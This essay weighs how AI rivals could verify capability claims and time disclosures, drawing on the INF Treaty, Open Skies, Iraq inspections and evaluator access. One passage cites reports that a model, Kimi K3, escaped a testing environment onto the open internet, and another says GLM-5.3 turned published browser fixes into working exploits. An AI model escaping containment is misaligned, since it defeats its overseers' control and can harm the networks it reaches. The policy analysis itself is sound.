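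The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. Inspectors counted the missiles at the start, watched the destruction and could return at short notice for 13 years. The complete ban made their work easier, because finding a single banned missile would have proved a violation.

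American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah. Votkinsk still made the SS-25, a permitted missile whose first stage looked like that of the banned SS-20. The Americans could X-ray sealed canisters leaving the factory. At SS-25 bases, inspectors measured the neutrons coming from a canister. The three warheads of an SS-20 give a different pattern from the single warhead of an SS-25, so inspectors could identify the missile without seeing how its warhead worked.

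A treaty needs checks for as long as it lasts. The INF Treaty's inspectors verified the destruction of the old missiles very well, but inspections ended in 2001. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and the treaty collapsed in 2019.

Rivals can also test a verification method before they have to rely on it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Joint Verification Experiment. In 1988, each superpower measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Their 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests came into force two years later.

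### When inspection helps an attacker

Inspection can be very useful, but rivals seldom agree to it. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that an inspection has to be thorough enough to reveal cheating, but not so thorough that it helps the other side attack. If no inspection meets both conditions, the two sides keep arming even though both would be better off with a deal.

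Silos were easy to check because they were already visible in satellite images, so counting them revealed little new information. A missile submarine is safe only while nobody knows where it is, and an inspector who could locate every submarine at any time could also help to sink them.

One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. United Nations inspectors suspected that the organisations that guarded Saddam Hussein were also hiding weapons documents, so a thorough search would have exposed how he protected himself. He had reason to fear this. In December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed some of these organisations, and the next month American newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections to eavesdrop on them. Iraq had destroyed its stocks of banned weapons years earlier but never convincingly proved it. After his capture, Saddam told an American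 interrogator that he had worried about revealing Iraq's weakness to Iran.

Inspection is riskier for AI models than for missiles in one respect, because anyone with full access to a model's weights could copy them. A test that returns only a score reveals much less, but its questions can also be sensitive. Bucknall and colleagues warn that testing whether a model can help build biological or nuclear weapons may expose secrets about those weapons. They consider joint research on verification methods and shared protocols more suitable for rivals, although a hostile partner might plant a hidden flaw in anything the two sides build together.

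The Open Skies Treaty let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another, but limited what they could learn by restricting them to agreed sensors of fixed resolution. Bucknall and colleagues note that the observed country could inspect the aircraft first, or supply its own. An AI equivalent might be a sealed computer that both sides have examined. It would run an agreed test and release only the score.

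### Confirming a result while the method stays secret

In early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that after a briefing from the American government, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

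This confirmation is much better evidence than the companies' word. The agency has expert cryptographers, and its reputation would suffer if the weaknesses weren't real. Two competitors reported similar findings. But the agency works closely with Washington, so an official in Beijing has less reason to trust it than a bank in London does. The public also doesn't know whether the agency repeated the work or only examined what the Americans showed it.

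A rival could check some claims of this kind without learning the method. Many systems use a public key, which anyone may see, and a matching private key, which its owner keeps secret. The rival could make a new pair and publish only the public key. If the companies returned the private key, they would prove they could break the system. But the test would reveal which algorithm was weak, and it would fail if the weakness was real but still took too long to exploit.

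METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had more access at Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, it used internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.

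Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement. METR has given them some reason to, because it also wrote that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, and an evaluator that depends on a company for access takes a risk by criticising it. But fast progress is good news for Anthropic's investors, so the finding was not simply embarrassing. The best check on METR would be a second evaluator with the same access and the freedom to disagree in public.

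In both cases, secrecy prevented only one kind of harm. A disclosure can speed up a race because a rival learns how to do something from it, or because the rival decides to hurry. Leaving out the methods prevents the first, but a rival that reads "about twice as fast" may still hurry. It also helps a rival to know that a problem has a solution, because a laboratory is more willing to spend a year looking for a weakness that it knows exists.

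### Why unreleased models matter

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows that mutual restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. For example, restraint might mean keeping pace with safety research that advances at half the firms' top speed. A firm that secretly works at full speed for six months before its rival notices then gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work, and it keeps that lead.

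Suppose a firm's own full-speed progress raises its profit by 10% a year and its rival's lowers it by 4%, so that racing together raises both firms' profits by 6% a year. If both discount future profits at 8% a year, the formula gives the longest delay at which restraint can last.

| Yearly risk of disaster when ahead of safety research | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| Below 3% | Restraint fails at any delay |
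| 3.2% | About 2 years |
| 3.5% | About 5½ years |
| 4% | About 13 years |
| 5% or more | Restraint can survive any delay |

These delays are long because the growth rates are low. If every rate in the example, including the risk, were ten times as high, the delays would be a tenth as long. Two years would become about two and a half months. Some companies take longer than that to release a finished model.

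Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before release, and they suggest placing an evaluator such as METR inside the company. The evaluator would have to report a change in the speed of progress quickly, but could leave out how the company achieved it. Openness doesn't guarantee restraint, because in their model both firms may still race, whatever the delay in revealing progress, if each expects the other to race.

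### What the US–China talks could carry

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Two months later, after the two presidents met in Shenzhen, Donald Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

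The incident channel could be useful before either side trusts the other. Khanna's letter describes press reports that in August Kimi K3 escaped from a testing environment and reached the open internet. If a Chinese model did that and began probing an American network, Washington might take it for an attack. If China quickly sent the time, the model's name and the addresses it had used, American engineers could check that account against their own records. Just saying it was an accident would do little to reassure Washington, because an attacker would say the same.

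The dialogue could also include a small version of the Joint Verification Experiment. American and Chinese laboratories could download the same open-weight model, run the same harmless tests and compare scores. Neither would reveal a secret, since both would already have the model. If the scores differed, the engineers would learn which settings caused the difference. The two governments would then have a method they both understood before anyone proposed using it on an unreleased model.

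Results on biological weapons or new hacking methods are poor topics for such talks, because the details would help the other side. General safety techniques are better. Bucknall and colleagues write that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and both countries were safer if neither had an accident.

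*The IAEA Solution*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models a more ambitious bargain in which the weaker side gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact does not need perfect monitoring, but when the rewards of leadership are high, it works only if the gap between the two sides is neither too large nor too small. Negotiators would therefore want to know whether three months or eight was the better estimate, and whether either side had something much better in reserve.

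### Public, confidential and delayed disclosure

Better information can also make a race worse. In the models of information and risk, two states that learn they are nearly level may cut corners if a small lead could settle the contest. An accurate report that Chinese AI models are only three months behind might alarm Washington more than a vague belief that they are well behind.

Hiding such a report is rarely a good answer. A gap measured on public models will soon come out anyway, since anyone can repeat the test. A government that doesn't know how large the gap is may also assume the worst, as the US Air Force did about Soviet missiles. The case for hiding a report is much stronger when it covers an unreleased model, because the report may then be the rival's only source of information.

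| Disclosure | Main benefit | How it could speed a race |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone can check the claim, and defenders hear at once | Rivals learn how close they are, and perhaps the method |
| Confidential, to a regulator or evaluator | The method stays secret while someone outside checks it | Rumours may exaggerate what outsiders can't see |
| Delayed | Defenders get time to prepare | Hidden progress continues during the delay, and rivals may suspect more than exists |

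For an open-weight model, public testing is usually best, because rivals already have the model and a neutral score corrects claims that overstate or understate its ability. For an unreleased model, a company could give the methods to an evaluator in confidence and let it publish a short finding about the model's ability and the pace of progress. The company and the evaluator should agree on the form of the finding before the evaluation starts, so that the company can't suppress an unwelcome result.

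Delay works best when defenders can use the time. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai said GLM-5.3 was good enough at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is enough for some tests, but few organisations could repair their systems in that time. The new controls also could not restrain every user, because users can remove a model's safeguards once they have its weights.

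Even publishing a fix can disclose the flaw. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. A company that delays disclosure to protect users should therefore count the delay from the day users can install the fix.
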